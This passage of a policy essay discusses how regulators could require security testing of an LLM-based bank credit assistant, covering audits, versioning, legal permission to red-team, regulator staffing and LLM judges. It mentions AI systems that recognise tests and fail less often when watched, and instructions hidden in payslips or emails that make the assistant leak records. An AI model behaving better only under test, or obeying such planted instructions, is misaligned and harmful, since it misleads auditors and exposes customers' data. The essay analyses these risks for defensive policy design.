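Part of deVadoss's proposal deals with systems that recognise tests. Suppose a system fails in 6% of real cases but fails 60% less often when it recognises a test. If it recognised every test, it would pass the audit 74% of the time. deVadoss would have the auditor choose a random sample of real cases in advance, keep the choice secret and check the results afterwards. The system cannot detect which cases will be checked, so its chance of passing falls to 0.2%.

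This works well for ordinary mistakes but poorly for attacks, because real cases contain only the attacks that people happen to try. In the earlier example, the bank's filter caught 14 hidden instructions in 9,000 applications. A random sample of 400 applications would contain fewer than one of those on average, so the credit assistant could pass the audit without facing any attack. The auditor could mix invented payslips into the real ones, but the model might recognise the invented ones.

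The expiry rules also leave out Event B, so after researchers publish a new attack, the certificate remains valid until it expires or monitoring detects enough failures. It would be better for the certificate to lapse if the vendor doesn't test against a credible new attack by a fixed deadline.

deVadoss has tested the proposal only in simulations, with no real AI system. The proposal also depends on an independent person judging whether each case was a failure. If the vendor judged the cases, it could pass its own product by calling every bad recommendation a reasonable difference of opinion.

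### Who has to test

The model's developer, the vendor and the bank each control part of the credit assistant, so a law has to specify who tests what. In the NIST workshops, responsibility for monitoring was still an open question. The most practical answer is to give each company the duties that only it can perform.

| Company | What it controls | What the law could require |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The hosted model and the date of each update | Announce updates, identify each version and keep the old one available while customers test the new one |
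| Vendor | The system prompt, filters and tools | Attack the complete assistant after changes and when new attacks appear, and repair it |
| Bank | The documents, mailboxes and staff permissions | Tell the vendor about new connections, and test any connection it builds itself |

One company also has to be responsible for testing the complete assistant. Otherwise each company could test only its own part, and nobody would find an attack that uses a broker's email to misuse a tool. The responsible company should normally be the vendor, because it put the parts together. If the bank adds a mailbox that the vendor doesn't support, the bank should be responsible for testing that change.

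The vendor can do this job only if it knows which model it is using. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine developers gave outsiders a way to verify that they were using the model described in the developer's safety report. Five documented a way for customers to choose a fixed version. But customers still have to trust that the version stays the same, because the developer could change a filter or hidden instruction without changing the version name.

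Identifying the exact version of a model that was tested is not very difficult technically. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents. A tester who records the code can check later that the model has not changed.

Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters to OpenAI's models by default, and Abraham and Bucknall report that OpenAI's own service doesn't apply the same ones. A vendor that moved from one service to the other would therefore need new attack tests, even if the model's name stayed the same.

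Abraham and Bucknall propose that three kinds of change should trigger action. A large shift in a model's abilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation. A smaller measurable shift in behaviour would require updated documentation. A change to a component, such as a filter or system prompt, would require disclosure within a fixed period. These rules are clearer than the AI Act's test for a substantial modification, although the thresholds still need to be worked out. They would also give the vendor the notice it needs for Event A. But all three depend on a change to the system, so a newly published attack would not trigger any of them.

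### Legal limits on testing

#### Privacy and trade secrets

Logs detailed enough to reveal an attack may contain payslips, addresses and account numbers. Privacy law can prevent a company from sharing such logs without consent, according to research that Rao and colleagues cite. Removing names may not be enough, because times and details of activity can still identify someone. Summaries protect privacy better but may leave out the sentence that carried the attack.

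Attack testing can use invented applicants, so a regulator could ask for the attack documents and results without seeing any customer's data. deVadoss's audit of real cases would need much stronger privacy protection, because someone has to read what real applicants submitted.

Companies have reason to keep test results secret, since details of their filters might help competitors and criminals. But a regulator can receive the full results in confidence and publish less sensitive facts, such as the test date, the model version, the types of attack and the number of outstanding repairs.

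#### Permission to attack

A vendor can usually attack its own software freely, but it needs permission to attack someone else's servers. Contracts can restrict even tests that only send prompts to a model. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms that restricted benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere's terms explicitly ban benchmarking. The other five restrict using their services to build competing products, which might or might not cover a security test.

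In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under a clause of this kind, and news reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Because testers can lose access this way, a legal duty to test should override any contract term that would prevent the test. Regulators could still let the developer set reasonable limits, such as a cap on requests per minute.

Researchers who work without a company's permission may also risk prosecution. The UK government plans to add a new defence to the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Recorded Future News' *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported in May 2026, citing people briefed on the plans, that the defence would cover only the scanning of internet-connected systems and that researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a weakness.

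This would be almost useless for testing the credit assistant. To find out whether it obeys instructions hidden in a payslip, a researcher would have to submit such a payslip and see what happened, because scanning the assistant wouldn't reveal this. Even with ordinary software, owners often want proof that a flaw is real before they fix it, and a researcher who had to stop at once couldn't provide it.

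The defence would also cover only British nationals with a particular accreditation. About 300 people hold it, or 0.4% of the UK's cyber security workforce. They would have to do the tests themselves, and the plans don't address AI tools that test on a researcher's behalf. The government reasonably worries that a broader defence would give criminals legal cover. The law could address this by making the defence depend on what researchers do, such as whether they avoid damage, delete any data they see and report the flaw promptly.

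*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, notes that exemptions from US copyright law give limited protection to research on protected systems. An exemption wouldn't necessarily protect a researcher who broke a company's terms of use. Abraham and Bucknall propose a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. It would cover good-faith testing for research, auditing or governance. Researchers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company within a set time. If the law excluded testing for commercial purposes, paid auditors would need separate permission.

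Companies may need some protection from penalties, because if every failed test could lead to a fine, their safest choice would be an easy test. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a safe harbour for companies that find a violation through systematic audits, report it promptly and correct it. It could reduce or waive their penalties, except in serious cases or cases of bad faith. This is sensible, provided that companies cannot use it to excuse leaving the same weakness open for months.

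#### Small companies

A vendor with 15 employees can't afford the same tests as a large bank, but its software might hold the records of customers at 40 banks. It makes more sense to base the amount of testing on the potential damage than on the size of the company, and then make the tests cheaper for small firms.

Regulators could maintain a shared collection of current attacks, or let vendors that use the same model pay jointly for skilled testers. A small vendor could also reduce the testing it needs by limiting what its product can do. For example, if the credit assistant couldn't send emails, a hidden instruction couldn't make it leak records by email, and the vendor could spend less time testing for leaks.

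### Regulators' staff and tools

Someone has to check whether companies do the tests. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that many US agencies lack critical capacity to oversee algorithms. Burnat and Davidson cite research suggesting that the EU's AI Office has too few resources for the evidence it has to assess. The UK also has only 300 accredited specialists to hire from.

Suppose a regulator employs 20 testers who each work 44 weeks a year. A full threat-led test of the kind used for large EU banks takes about 44 person-weeks, so the regulator could carry out 20 a year. If two people could do a simpler test in a week, the regulator could carry out 440 of those a year. At that rate, if it supervised 2,000 high-risk systems, it would test each one about once every four and a half years.

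Random inspections could still influence companies between visits if the fines were high enough. In this example, a vendor has a 22% chance of an inspection each year. If it saves €100,000 a year by not testing, and an inspector would always notice the missing tests, the fine has to exceed about €455,000 to make testing the cheaper choice.

Automation could let regulators do more with the same staff. Elahi, Liu and colleagues argue in *Towards a Secure Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) that the technical infrastructure for enforcing AI rules does not yet exist. They built a prototype that lets a regulator retest a deployed system automatically and compare the results with the system's pre-launch scores. It chooses the inputs and test times at random and masks the inputs to make cheating harder.

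They also warn that commercial monitoring tools can create conflicts of interest, which is a good reason for regulators to have their own. But they demonstrated the prototype on only one open-source system. The prototype mainly checks whether a system still works correctly, fairly, efficiently and robustly. To find new weaknesses in the credit assistant, a regulator would also need people or programs to invent new attacks.

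Software must then judge the results, because no inspector can read thousands of answers a day. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, argues that companies should measure compliance continuously during use, and built a system that uses language models as judges. In a test on 49 examples, four small models agreed with the reference answers only 51.5% to 69.1% of the time. Changing the order of the questions reduced agreement by up to 25 percentage points.

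Larger models would probably do better than these, which were small enough to run on a laptop. But even a good judge can be too inaccurate for rare failures. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless results as successful attacks, 3,000 harmless results would produce 30 false alarms. A true success rate of 0.1% would add only three correct reports. People would have to check all 33 reports and sample the results marked safe for attacks the judge missed.

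### Three ways to write the duty

A legislator can require a result (the system stays secure), a process (the vendor tests at certain times) or a measured rate (the share of attacks that succeed stays below a set limit). The regulator checks something different in each case.

| Duty | Example for the credit assistant | What the regulator can verify | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | No outsider obtains customer records | Whether a known leak happened | Someone has to notice the leak and trace its cause |
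| Process | Test every relevant new attack within five working days | The date of each publication, test and repair | The vendor can run weak tests on time |
| Measured rate | Fewer than 1% of specified attacks succeed, with 95% confidence, until 30 June | The attacks, results and calculation, which it can repeat | The vendor may do well on those attacks and badly on others |

An outcome duty gives the vendor the most freedom. The vendor could protect records by testing more, adding filters or removing the email tool. In Burnat and Davidson's model, liability for harm makes a vendor take more care even when it controls most of the evidence about its product, because the penalty doesn't depend on that evidence. But the duty takes effect only after something has gone wrong, and a small vendor might go bankrupt before it could compensate everyone. The duty can also penalize a careful vendor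 that has an unlucky leak and spare a careless one that has none.

A process duty is the easiest to enforce before any harm occurs, because a missing test record proves a violation once the deadline has passed. Weak tests are harder to deal with, but the rule could require the vendor to keep the attack documents and the assistant's answers so that an inspector could rerun some of the attacks.

Customers learn the most from a measured rate, but measuring it takes the most work. To show that an assistant meets the limit in the table, a tester needs about 300 attacks to fail in a row, and has to run more if any succeed. If the regulator published the attacks in advance, the vendor could train the assistant to resist those and little else. So the regulator would have to keep some attacks secret and replace them often, which takes skilled staff it may not have.

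For most high-risk systems, the best choice is a process duty with fixed deadlines for testing and repair, backed by liability for any harm that still occurs. Regulators could reserve requirements based on measured rates for systems whose failure would affect very large numbers of people. For the credit assistant, the vendor might have five working days to test a newly published attack. If the attack worked, the vendor would have to switch off the affected tool or block the method the same day, then complete a proper repair within 30 days.
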